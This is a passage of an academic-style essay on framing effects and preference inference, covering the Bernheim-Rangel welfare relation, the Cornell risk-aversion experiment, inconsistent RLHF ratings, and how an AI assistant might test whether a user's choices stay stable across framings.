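Her other choices reveal the error. With all four drinks in stock, she finds tea and cocoa in the first aisle and buys cocoa. If the tea sells out, coffee takes its place and she buys coffee. If the cocoa sells out too, juice takes its place and she buys juice. Removing tea changed her choice from cocoa to coffee, so she prefers cocoa to tea. Removing cocoa changed her choice from coffee to juice, so she prefers coffee to cocoa. She therefore prefers coffee to tea.

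The store never varied its layout, so P* was based on too narrow a record. If someone moved the coffee to the first aisle and the tea to the second, she would buy coffee, and P* would no longer rank tea above it. An assistant could discover this by trying different layouts. Masatlioglu and colleagues also acknowledge that Bernheim and Rangel wanted analysts to account for a person's mistaken beliefs about what is on the menu. Even so, an assistant that relies on agreement across framings has to know whether the user noticed the option she never chooses.

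Rubinstein and Salant give an example in which the person considers every option but misreports her preferences. She ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and as d, b, a, c on another. Suppose that whenever she reverses two options by mistake, she also reverses everything that truly lies between them. The reports disagree about c and d, so one of them reverses that pair. Under this assumption, a and b must truly lie between c and d, so the same report reverses them too. She therefore prefers a to b, even though both reports put b above a.

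If c is truly better than d, the second report reverses them, so it must also reverse a and b if both truly lie between c and d. Since it ranks b above a, the true order must be c, a, b, d. The first report fits this order too, because it only swaps a and b. If d is truly better than c, the same reasoning gives d, a, b, c. Rubinstein and Salant rule out every other order, so a is better than b even though both reports rank b above a.

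This conclusion depends entirely on the assumption about how she makes mistakes, and an analyst would need a great deal of confidence in that assumption to overrule two matching answers. Ferreira describes the search for choices that deserve deference as a search for a reliable "way to disrespect choice", a phrase he takes from Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, who also favor models of how people decide. P* doesn't require such confidence, because it never overrules a choice that the analyst admits as evidence.

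### Rival explanations of the same choices

Several models can fit the same choices but disagree about what is good for the person. Masatlioglu and colleagues give two explanations for the person described earlier, who takes a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and a from all three. She may like c best, then a, then b, but overlook c whenever b is also on the menu. Or she may like a best, then b, then c, but overlook a when only a and c are available. She prefers a to b in both explanations, so their method ranks a above b and leaves the position of c open. P* ranks b above c, which would be wrong if the first explanation is true.

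Suppose a shopper chooses a light laptop over a fast one until the store adds a slightly worse version of the fast one, and then she buys the fast one. The extra model may have drawn her attention to a laptop she would have preferred all along. Or she may have noticed every laptop from the start, and the extra model gave her a reason to buy the fast one because it was clearly better than the new one. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, show that analysts can rewrite many other models of choice as special cases of limited attention. So even if a limited-attention model fits her choices well, that does not show that limited attention caused them.

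The explanation can greatly affect estimates of welfare. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, models consumers who have the same preferences but ignore any product priced above a personal limit. He compares this with a standard model in which everyone considers the product but values it differently, and income does not affect the choice. Any pattern of purchases that fits the standard model also fits his.

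Suppose 80 of 100 people buy a product at $10, 50 buy it at $20, and nobody buys it at $60 or more. On the standard account, the 30 people who stop buying at $20 value the product at between $10 and $20, so each loses at most $10 from the price rise. On Patel's account, everyone values it at $60, provided that some people still consider it at every lower price. The 30 people stop buying because they no longer consider the product, and each loses $50, the difference between its $60 value to them and the original $10 price. The 50 who keep buying lose $10 each on both accounts. Patel proves that the standard model underestimates the losses from price rises if his model is true, and he expects that researchers will often find it hard to tell which model is true.

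AI researchers have the same problem when they try to infer people's preferences from their behavior. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a proposal that an AI system should learn a person's biases along with her preferences. The paper cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that simplicity alone cannot single out the sensible explanations of a person's behavior, or even rule out the hypothesis that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

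Goldin and Reck cite Jean-Michel Benkert and Nick Netzer for the result that even a fully specified model is sometimes not enough to recover preferences from choices. Suppose an assistant knows that a user always books the first hotel that is good enough, and that every hotel on the list is good enough for her. She will book whichever comes first. Her choices will agree if the list is always alphabetical and conflict if the assistant shuffles it, but either way they don't show which hotel she likes best.

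An analyst may not need a model just to get a definite answer. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin applied two methods to standard laboratory and field data. The methods make no assumptions about how people decide, yet they typically left little ambiguity about what to select from each menu. This weakens the argument that economists need models to fill large gaps, but a definite answer is not necessarily right, as with the one P* gave about tea and coffee.

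Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest that an analyst who believes their model first accept the rankings it supports, then use a model-free method for the remaining pairs. For an assistant, this makes sense only if it has evidence that the user overlooked something. If it adopted any model that fit her choices, it could overrule her based on an explanation no better supported than the alternatives.

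### Is there a true preference to recover?

These models assume that the person has a true ranking and that something interferes with it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They use "preference purification" to mean attempts to reconstruct what a person would have chosen if her reasoning had been free of error. In their view, economists who attempt this picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, but do not explain how this inner agent forms its preferences.

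They illustrate the problem with a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Some students received a coffee mug and said what prices they would sell it for. Others said, for various sums, whether they would rather have the money or a mug. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. This seems irrational, since being told that you already own a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much. But the difference does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

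Better reasoning might not settle such cases. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and knows everything in any publication or database. Otherwise he is like Joe, an ordinary man who is more likely to choose food that a cafeteria displays prominently. There is no obvious reason why SuperReasoner would be equally likely to take a cream cake wherever it stood on the counter. He knows the cake's ingredients and its effects on his health, but how much he wants it may still depend on whether it is in front of him.

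They accept that some mistakes are clear. If energy suppliers sell the same electricity under different tariffs, a customer who pays more than necessary has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. No such ranking exists for a choice between a mug and money.

Purification is riskier when someone has to act on the result. Infante and colleagues discuss a method that Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed for a physician choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but her answers conflict with expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The physician would fit prospect theory to her answers, remove the extra weight she gave to losses and the distortions in how she weighed probabilities, and use the corrected preferences to choose the treatment.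 If she never had preferences that fit expected utility theory, the physician would be basing the choice on the theory and attributing it to her.

This criticism is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel's approach, because the basic version of P* does not depend on an inner ranking. Infante and colleagues still call that version "rather unhelpful" because it leaves so much unranked. For a woman who values a mug at $7.12 as a seller and $3.12 as a chooser, P* gives a range, as it does for the man with the football tickets, and that range is reasonable to report even if she has no true price.

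Infante and colleagues think the approach comes closer to purification when analysts delete choices that people made with impaired attention or reasoning. Even after those deletions, P* ranks only the pairs on which the remaining choices agree, so the analyst does not have to assume that SuperReasoner would be immune to the display. She would need to assume an inner agent again only if she kept deleting choices until none conflicted.

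Bernheim's view is still open to a related objection. In 2008, he noted that people can make systematic choices by following a procedure, without any coherent objectives. For example, a traveler may choose hotels with a checklist, first ruling out those without parking and then those far from the station. Her choices would satisfy the standard axioms and look as if she were maximizing something. This was no problem for his view at the time, but in 2016 he argued for deferring to choices as judgments, so it matters whether the traveler has judged the hotels or just followed a habit. Finding that she makes the same choice under every framing would not settle this, but an assistant could ask her why she uses the checklist.

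Sugden draws a more radical conclusion. Thoma (2020) explains that he gives up ranking outcomes by a person's interests and ranks only the sets of options open to her. An assistant that followed Sugden would try to give its user good opportunities without judging which one she should take. It would not have to search for her true preferences, but it would still have to decide how to present those opportunities.

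### Incommensurable values and the role of an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI researchers rely too heavily on preferences, both to describe people and to decide what AI systems should do. One common model assumes that the probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to exp(k·U(c)), where U(c) is the option's expected utility to her and k measures how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random when k is zero and almost always picks the best option when k is large.

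This model treats departures from the best choice as noise, but framing effects are systematic. For example, the patient's choice between surgery and radiotherapy depends on which rates her doctor quotes. If she hears each version half the time, she picks each treatment half the time. A system that ignored the wording would conclude that both treatments have the same utility for her, although she may care a great deal about which one she gets. P* at least leaves the two treatments unranked instead of ranking them as equal.

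Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a single utility scale cannot represent incommensurable values, which have no common measure of how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. They suggest representations that allow for unranked options. P* also leaves some options unranked, but only where choices conflict. Suppose a musician must choose between touring and going home to care for her father. She might choose to go home under every wording without thinking that caring for him is better than her music. P* would still rank going home higher because she always chooses it.

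Her consistency is enough for an assistant that only has to book her train home. But the assistant should not treat the choice as a measurement and calculate how large a concert fee would make up for missing a month with her father. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so the assistant would also need to know why she is going. If her father recovers, her earlier answers may no longer apply, however stable they were.

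Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly that a general-purpose assistant should not aim to match a user's preferences at all, because preferences change and conflict across contexts, which makes it unclear what matching them would mean. They propose that the assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake would negotiate and agree on. They present this as part of a research agenda and do not claim that their arguments are decisive.

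The proposal to defer to stable choices is vulnerable to part of this argument. A user may want to send her neighbor a threatening letter however the choice is framed. P* then ranks sending it above not sending it, because P* depends only on her choices, not the neighbor's. A good assistant would still refuse to help. Deference to stable choices can therefore be at most part of what an assistant owes people, and it applies best to decisions that mainly affect the user.

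Within those decisions, a standard of good assistance still needs a rule for interpreting the user's choices. An instruction to be a good assistant doesn't specify whether the patient's assistant should quote survival or death rates, or what it should conclude if her answer depends on which it quotes. Any standard that people agreed on would presumably include respect for her decisions, so the assistant would still have to work out what she has decided.

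Whether people agree on the standard could also depend on framing. Infante and colleagues point out that context affects people's judgments as well as their choices. For example, people may report being more or less satisfied with their lives depending on which part of their lives they have just been thinking about. They might likewise endorse one rule when asked whether an assistant should "protect" users from bad decisions and another when asked whether it should "overrule" them. Whoever negotiates the standard would have to check for this and decide what to do if the answers conflict.

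## How stable are people's choices, and how do they resolve conflicts once shown them?

In the disease problem, 72 percent of the students who read the "saved" wording chose the certain program, compared with 22 percent of those who read the "die" wording. If the two groups were alike, between 50 and 94 percent of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording. The share would be 94 percent if 72 percent would choose the certain program only under the "saved" wording and another 22 percent only under the "die" wording. Researchers have to give the same people both wordings to find out how many switch.

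### The same students under seven framings

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, did this with 596 students at Cornell University, 237 of whom returned for a second session two to four weeks later. The students made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement and were paid $40.25 per session whatever they chose. Each amount of money in the choices was what they would have available to spend every year from age 65.

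In one version, a student could choose at age 35 between a safe investment paying $100,000 a year and a risky one with an even chance of going well or badly by age 50. If it went well, she could take $150,000 a year, or an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. If it went badly, she could take $72,000, or an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

The researchers presented these decisions in seven ways. In some, students saw one decision by itself. In others, they saw the whole sequence or compared two complete plans. One plan was to gamble again only if the first investment went badly. Students could see it as two rounds of chance, or as a single draw with a 50 percent chance of $150,000, a 25 percent chance of $108,000 and a 25 percent chance of $52,000. In one comparison between two plans, 25 percent of students chose a particular plan when they saw two rounds, and 43 percent chose it when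 they saw a single draw.

Among the 237 students who came to both sessions, 22.4 percent of the comparisons between framings initially produced conflicting choices. The median student had six conflicts, and only 4 percent of students had none. The researchers then let the students reconsider, with these results:

| What differed between the two framings | Conflicting choices at first | Conflicting choices after two sessions of reconsidering |
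|---|---|---|
| Whether the student saw what else could have happened | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Whether she decided after learning how the first investment went, or in advance | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Whether she made only the later decisions, or the earlier one too | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Whether she built a plan step by step, or compared complete plans | 24.1% | 11.0% |
| Whether she saw the plans as sequences of decisions, or as lotteries | 22.1% | 8.1% |
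| Whether the lotteries had two rounds, or one | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| All comparisons | 22.4% | 8.4% |

Choices about a single step were more stable than choices between complete plans, which require the student to combine several chances and amounts.

### How much of the switching comes from the framing?

People also change their answers when the question stays the same. Some of the returning students faced the same amounts of money in both sessions. Before they reconsidered anything, 27.5 percent of their choices in the second session differed from their choices under the same framing in the first. This is higher than the 22.4 percent rate of conflict between framings within one session. The comparison is imperfect, because the students had weeks to change their minds and may have learned from the first session. Still, researchers cannot attribute every conflict to the framing. They could better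 isolate its effect by also repeating some questions word for word in the same session.

Individuals can also switch their choices while the average stays almost unchanged. In a blog post about the experiment, *Dan Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball* (2020), Kimball writes that grouping or separating risks changed people's choices in idiosyncratic ways but had little systematic effect on how much risk they would accept.

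Economists summarize this willingness with a number called relative risk aversion. It is zero for someone who cares only about the average payoff, and it rises with the amount she would give up for certainty. The researchers estimate that the typical student's initial number was about 0.75, 0.67 and 0.76 under the three framings with enough data. Each estimate is uncertain by about a fifth, and their model treats every conflict as an error. If the model is roughly right, someone choosing a default investment for all the students could use any of the three framings, but someone advising one student could not, because that student's answers might depend on which framing she saw.

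### What people did with their conflicts

After the students made all their choices, the researchers showed them pairs of their own conflicting choices side by side and asked whether the two situations were different enough for different choices to make sense. A student who thought the choices should match could pick either option for both. She could also swap her two choices, or change her mind and keep them as they were. As a check, the researchers mixed in some pairs that already agreed.

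The students made their choices match in 46.0 percent of the conflicts they saw. They changed only 1.9 percent of the pairs that already agreed, so the question alone did not make them revise. Each session had two rounds of revision, and the researchers also let students rank any plans they had chosen in a circle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. These circles fell from 38.1 percent of those possible to 5.3 percent by the end. About a third of the students then had no conflicts between framings, while 15 percent still had more than five.

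When students kept a conflict, they said 57 percent of the time that the situations were different enough for different choices, and 25 percent of the time that some options were equally good to them. They rarely said they did not know what they preferred.

Reconsidering did not reduce one kind of conflict, in which some students made different later decisions depending on whether they had turned down the safe investment themselves or the screen had started them on the risky path. This happened in about 14 percent of comparisons, both before and after they reconsidered. One explanation is that someone who has given up a guaranteed $100,000 judges later amounts against it. The researchers' model of this idea predicted more gambling after a student had turned down the safe option, but about as many choices moved toward safety as toward risk. If some students do care about what they gave up,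 a planner may have to treat it as part of the outcome instead of the framing.

On average, the students revised toward riskier choices. If the researchers' model is correct, this was because the students made fewer errors, not because they had become more willing to take risks. Most students appeared to like the gambles at the odds on offer, so their errors tended to make them look too cautious. The estimated variance of the errors fell by about 70 percent over the two sessions, while average risk aversion hardly changed.

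The researchers also tested whether students revised toward the choices they had made under simpler framings, and found no sign that they did. An assistant therefore could not assume that its user would settle on the answer they gave to the simplest version of a question.

### Choosing the rule before the option

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, then tested whether they followed those rules when choosing between lotteries with real prizes of up to $30. Most of the six rules were about consistency across different menus, not across different wordings of one menu. One rule was that a person who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. If a participant adopted this rule, it might be used to choose between A and C for her.

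Participants adopted the rules about 85 percent of the time. To check that they were not just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered a reversed version of each rule, such as taking C over A in the same example. Participants adopted these about 10 percent of the time. In their appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60 percent of participants adopted all six rules, and 64.5 percent adopted none of the reversed ones.

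Participants who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. When the researchers showed them a conflict between a rule and their lottery choices, participants changed the choices in 47 percent of cases and dropped the rule in 13 percent. In just over a third of cases, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

The results differed between rules. Under independence, one of the six, a person who chooses lottery p over lottery q should also choose a coin flip between p and a third lottery over a coin flip between q and the same third lottery. Benjamin and colleagues report that participants who had adopted independence revised their choices to fit it only 34 percent of the time. Varaine has since reanalyzed the data and repeated the experiment to study such differences.

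People revised their choices at similar rates in the two experiments, although only one experiment paid people according to their choices. This makes it less likely that the Cornell students left so many conflicts unresolved only because they had no money at stake. In both experiments, people often kept a conflict after seeing it, so an assistant that points out an inconsistency cannot assume the user will resolve it.

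### Framing in human feedback for AI systems

Developers often train AI models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce responses with high predicted ratings. If ratings depend on wording, this process can teach a model to respond to the wording as though it mattered to people.

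Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many ratings do not express a stable preference. They asked 15 people to rate how harmful it would be to answer various requests, on a scale from 1 to 100. The requests included two pairs that the researchers considered equivalent except for wording. The average ratings of the two versions differed by a mean of 17.7 points across the pairs, and only one of the two differences was statistically significant.

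The survey had fifteen participants and two pairs of requests, too few to show how common such effects are. Its figures are also hard to reconcile. The reported average and spread imply that one pair's average rating moved by about 26 points, but the researchers also report that only about 13 percent of participants, or two people, ever moved by 15 points or more. Both can be true only if those two people moved across almost the whole scale and nearly everyone else moved by just under 15 points in the same direction.

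Their larger analyses use existing data. In one dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent:

| Subject of the two requests | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Educational backgrounds of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
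| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The two versions of the app request have almost identical average ratings, although more than a fifth of people rated them very differently. A study that showed each version to a separate group would have found almost no effect. For the reactor request, the averages differed too, and one person rated one version 100 and the other 0.

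These results don't isolate the effect of wording. Nobody in PluriHarms rated exactly the same request twice, so the data don't show how much ratings would vary even if the wording stayed the same. A single researcher also judged which requests were equivalent. Only one of the app requests asks for "detailed steps", so a careful person might consider it more harmful.

The other dataset, PRISM, shows that ratings can vary even when the wording doesn't. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated the same model's identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. For example, one person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. They selected these cases because the ratings conflicted, so the sample doesn't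 show how often people contradict themselves. Their estimates of that rate across all similar pairs in PRISM range from 20 to 55 percent, depending on which pairs they count. Only 65 of the 136 conflicts behind the lower figure involve identical replies, and the rest may reflect real differences between the replies.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the least consistent raters would change whether the majority judges a request harmful in 18.6 percent of cases. They measure consistency here by how much a person's ratings vary across different requests on the same theme, so someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from dangerous ones could look inconsistent. The figure shows that the choice of raters matters, but it is weak evidence about framing. The researchers leave open whether excluding or discounting inconsistent people would produce a better model.

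### What a switch costs

The share of people who switch does not measure how much anyone loses by switching, because two people can switch equally often and lose very different amounts. Manski and Sheshinski show that to find the policy that best constrains or influences choices, a planner has to multiply how likely people are to choose each option by how much they value it. With two options, a person's expected loss is the probability that she picks the worse one, multiplied by how much worse it is for her.

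In the Cornell choices, a count of conflicts would treat students the same even if choosing the wrong option costs some of them much more than others. Suppose a student can have $150,000 a year, or an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. If her relative risk aversion is 1.576, the two options are equally good for her, and switching costs her nothing. If it is 1, the gamble is worth about $155,900 a year to her, so taking the safe option costs her the equivalent of about $5,900 a year. If it is 5, the gamble is worth only about $126,800 a year to her, so taking it costs her the equivalent of about $23,200 a year.

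A rare switch can matter more than a common one. If one user in a hundred loses $10,000 because of how a choice is framed, the average loss is $100. If half of all users switch between two hotels and lose $2 each, the average loss is $1. An assistant that ranked decisions by how often people switch would spend more effort on the hotel choice.

Calculating the loss, however, requires knowing which option is better for the person. Manski and Sheshinski assume that people have stable preferences, even if they fail to act on them. If a student had no preference between the safe income and the gamble until she saw the question, the three calculations describe possible students, and she may not be any of them.

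### Does revision reveal a preference or form one?

When the Cornell students explained why they had revised their choices, 46 percent of the time they said they had made a mistake at first, and 38 percent of the time they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for consistency. But the first suggests that the student already had a preference and failed to express it, while the second suggests that she formed or changed it during the experiment.

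If the students were uncovering settled preferences, their revised choices should agree from one session to the next more often than their original choices did. Among students who faced the same amounts both times, the original choices agreed 72.5 percent of the time and the revised choices 77.7 percent. This suggests that they were not just removing conflicts at random, but more than a fifth of their revised choices still differed between sessions. Some conflicts also returned, with the conflict rate rising from 11.0 percent at the end of the first session to 15.1 percent at the start of the second.

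The students may have revised partly because they thought the researchers wanted consistency. The screen told them that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another, and the researchers now recommend "and" instead. Matching options also had the same letters under both framings, which could have hinted that the choices should match. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that only a few experiments have tested whether such conflicts are mistakes, and that both main approaches involve some "education" or "preaching".

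Other experiments that Benjamin and colleagues review give evidence on both sides. In a 2021 study, Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman had people make 25 risky choices twice and then let them revise some. An index of consistency, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.676 to 0.761, although nobody had pointed out a conflict. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against obeying the independence rule in two problems. People rated the argument against the rule as more convincing in both problems, even though most had obeyed it in one of them. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that a rule looks more attractive when researchers present it without the reasons for breaking it. If so, how people resolve a conflict depends partly on how someone explains it to them.

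The case for an earlier preference is strongest when the conflict comes from difficult arithmetic, which the disease problem doesn't involve. A student who misjudges two rounds of chance can see that they amount to a single draw and choose accordingly. Conflicts of this kind fell from 26.1 to 8.9 percent.

Barbara McNeil and colleagues in 1988 and James Druckman in 2001 showed people both wordings of problems like this at once. The share who took the risky option fell between the shares under the separate wordings. Druckman treats the combined wording as a measure of people's preferences free of any particular framing. McNeil and colleagues say only that it may be more helpful, because it draws attention to both the good and the bad side of the outcome. Neither study recorded the same person's choice under each wording, so they can't show whether people whose choice would have depended on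 the wording returned to an earlier view or formed a new one.

Asking people to write down their reasons also had mixed results. It eliminated the difference in choices between the "lives saved" and "lives lost" wordings in one experiment by Paul Miller and N. S. Fagley, but only reduced it in three by Winston Sieck and Frank Yates. Writing down reasons can make some kinds of judgment worse, so people who show a smaller framing effect have not necessarily chosen better.

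The most direct support for deferring to choices that agree across framings comes from the pairs in which the Cornell students had already chosen consistently. When the researchers invited them to reconsider, the students kept those choices 98 percent of the time. But a wish to look consistent may also have encouraged this, and each pair covered only two framings of an imaginary investment.

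## Could an assistant probe one person across many framings?

In the Cornell experiment, economists wrote the seven framings, all about one kind of investment. An assistant would have to write framings for a single user, about whatever she was deciding.

### A procedure

Suppose a user who is about to retire can take either a pension of $1,100 a month for life or a single payment of $200,000. The assistant could probe her choice in six steps:

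1. It lists everything she would get under each option, including the dates, the tax and what her children would inherit.
2. It writes many versions of the question, changing the order, the pre-selected option or the wording.
3. It compares each version with the list and discards any that adds, omits or alters a fact.
4. It asks her to choose under each version, or predicts what she would choose.
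5. It repeats some versions word for word, to see how often her answer changes when the question doesn't.
6. It reports which option she chose, how often, and which versions led her to choose differently.

Nobody appears to have built or tested a system that does all of this for one person, but AI researchers have tried some of the steps separately. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) automated the second and third steps to test language models. One model rewrote about 24,000 decisions from medicine, law, ethics and personal relationships. The rewrites hinted at a particular value, stressed immediate or distant consequences, or made the consequences more vivid. Another model scored the rewrites, partly on whether they kept the facts, and its scores correlated fairly well with human judgments (0.62 to 0.81).

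Checking that the versions all state the same facts is difficult. In one example from Hwang and colleagues, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a post unsafe for people" in one version and "a contested idea raising an open debate" in another. They treat the underlying facts as the same, but someone who reads only that an idea is contested has not learned that it is harmful. If the assistant's versions differed like this, the user might give conflicting answers only because they had received different information.

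Small logical gaps between framings are also easy to miss. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a vote between A and B in two ways that it calls logically equivalent. In the first, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if less than half the voters choose B. In the second, those who chose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. If the vote splits exactly in half, people who chose B survive under the first description, but the second doesn't cover that case. Readers of the second description also have to work out that anyone who chooses A will live, which is explicit in the first.

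Ghafouri and colleagues offer the closest existing proposal to the whole procedure. They want developers to test whether the people rating AI responses are consistent by repeating some items later, rewording others, changing the order, and comparing ratings of related items. A developer can then exclude ratings that fail these tests or give them less weight. An assistant has only one user, so it can't replace her with someone more consistent.

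Ghafouri and colleagues also point out a problem that consistency tests cannot detect. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Similarly, the retiree may say under every version that she wants the "safe" option. If she means the one that leaves her with money in the bank, but the assistant takes her to mean the one with guaranteed payments, it will misreport her answer even though the answer is stable.

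### When a slip looks like a conflict

Suppose the retiree has a settled preference for the pension, but 2 percent of the time she misreads the question or presses the wrong button. If her slips are independent, the chance that she picks the pension under all 100 versions is 0.98 to the power 100, or about 13 percent. An assistant that required complete agreement would treat her preference as unsettled 87 percent of the time. With ten versions, she would pick the pension under all of them 82 percent of the time. Real conflicts already remove rankings from P* as they accumulate, and slips speed up the loss.

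People may be much less reliable than this on difficult questions. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to choose between pairs of life stories, and repeated one pair four weeks later. People made the same choice 74 percent of the time. If all the changes were slips, the slip rate would be about 15 percent, since two answers match when both are slips or neither is, and 0.85² + 0.15² is about 0.74. Someone with that slip rate would give her preferred answer to ten versions in a row only about 20 percent of the time. But some people may have changed their minds over the four weeks, so the true slip rate is probably lower than 15 percent.

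A tolerance threshold would help, but it would also hide some real framing effects. If the assistant accepts up to five exceptions in 100, it will recognize the retiree's preference more than 98 percent of the time at a slip rate of 2 percent. But she will also pass the test if three particular wordings reliably make her choose the single payment, even though P* would then leave the two options unranked.

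Repeating the exceptions helps to separate slips from choices caused by the wording. With a 2 percent slip rate, the assistant can expect about two exceptions in 100 versions. It can ask her each of those versions twice more. If the first answer was a slip, she has a one in 2,500 chance of making the same slip both times. If the wording caused her choice, she will probably choose the single payment again.

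This check works well for wordings that always change her choice. If a wording changes it only half the time, asking once will miss the effect half the time and leave no exception to follow up. Asking every version five times would reduce the chance of missing it to one in 32, but she would have to answer 500 questions.

Someone also has to decide how rare an exception must be before the assistant ignores it. Ghafouri and colleagues count two ratings on a 100-point scale as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points, which is roughly how much one person's ratings typically vary in their data. They suggest that choosing A over B in 75 percent of contexts can count as a weak preference. But that rate could also come from someone who has no preference, or from someone whose choices depend on the wording, so the assistant would need to check which versions produced the exceptions.

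A person who disliked the exceptions would have a reason to call them noise. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) raises this concern about correcting human feedback for behavioral effects, since someone might use such corrections to remove inconvenient answers. Fixing the threshold before collecting any answers would make this harder.

### Testing how a framing works

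If the assistant has enough repeated answers, it can also test an explanation of how a framing affects the user. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) study a fixed set of options, some of which carry a label such as "bestseller". In their model, a label can make an option more attractive but never less, and it doesn't change how attractive the others are. The person always picks the option she finds most attractive at that moment, but her tastes may vary between occasions. The same mathematics describes one person on many occasions or many people on one occasion.

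Suppose a user chooses repeatedly among three hotels. She picks hotel a 70 percent of the time when none has a label, 45 percent when only b or only c has one, and 10 percent when both b and c do. These figures contradict the model, even though it seems natural that more labels on other hotels would draw her away from a.

Labeling b alone costs hotel a 25 percentage points, and so does labeling c alone. According to the model, labeling both can draw her away only on occasions when one of the labels would have done so by itself. The two labels can therefore cost a at most 50 points, which would leave it with at least 20 percent, but she picks it only 10 percent of the time. In symbols, the model requires

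P(no labels) − P(b labeled) − P(c labeled) + P(both labeled) ≥ 0,

where P is the probability of choosing a, and here the sum is 0.70 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.10 = −0.10. Cheung and Masatlioglu prove that if choices satisfy conditions like this for every combination of labels, the model can explain them, and otherwise it cannot.

If the user's choices fail the test, the assistant learns that the labels do more than add appeal to the hotels that carry them. For example, she may infer that something is wrong with the only hotel without a label. If her choices pass, the assistant still doesn't know which hotel is best for her, because a label might attract her by giving her useful information or by exploiting a habit.

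The test also needs far more answers than one person could give. If she chose 50 times under each of the four arrangements, the sum would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a result of −10. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 318 choices under each arrangement, or nearly 1,300 in total. A booking site could collect that many choices from its customers in an afternoon, but the result would describe the customers as a group.

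### Why asking changes the answers

Even 100 questions would take too long for many decisions. Abdel Haq and colleagues' participants spent a median of 2.2 minutes on each pair of life stories, so 100 pairs would take them more than three and a half hours. People also get tired. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had participants make 26 choices between lotteries and interrupted them after every six to look for camouflaged animals in pictures. A tired user might accept whatever the assistant had pre-selected. Her later answers would then conflict with her earlier ones because the probe was long, even if no version of the question would have swayed her at the start.

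Memory is harder to deal with. Suppose the assistant first describes the pension as receiving $1,100 a month, and then as giving up $200,000 in exchange for a monthly income. The retiree already knows the first description when she reads the second, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given if she had seen the second first. Researchers deal with order effects by giving different people the questions in different orders and comparing averages. One person can go through the questions in only one order, so the assistant can't separate the effect of a description from the effect of everything that came before it.

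A user who recognizes the question may also repeat her earlier answer to avoid looking foolish. Ellis and Huang didn't tell participants that they would use the second half of the choices to measure how well AI agents predicted them, because participants might have tried to match their earlier answers. An assistant could also hide the purpose of its questions, but that would mislead the person it was trying to defer to. Even honest answers may not reveal what she wanted beforehand, since some of the Cornell students said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted.

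The assistant could mix the versions with unrelated questions, which makes the probe longer, or spread them over several weeks, which gives the user time to change her mind. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) observes that surveys meant to teach AI systems people's moral views usually assume that those views are stable. It cites research in which people's judgments about whether to sacrifice some people to save others changed over time. If the retiree prefers the pension in March and the single payment in May, she might be responding to the wording, or her daughter might have asked for help with a deposit on a house.

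Another way to reduce the number of questions is active learning, in which a program uses the answers so far to choose the next question. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) notes that this method commonly assumes stable preferences and limited variability in responses, and questions whether it is reliable when these assumptions fail. The probe is meant to test whether this user's preferences are stable. A program that assumed they were might treat an early answer as settled and never ask the version of the question whose answer would have contradicted it.

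### Predicting the answers instead

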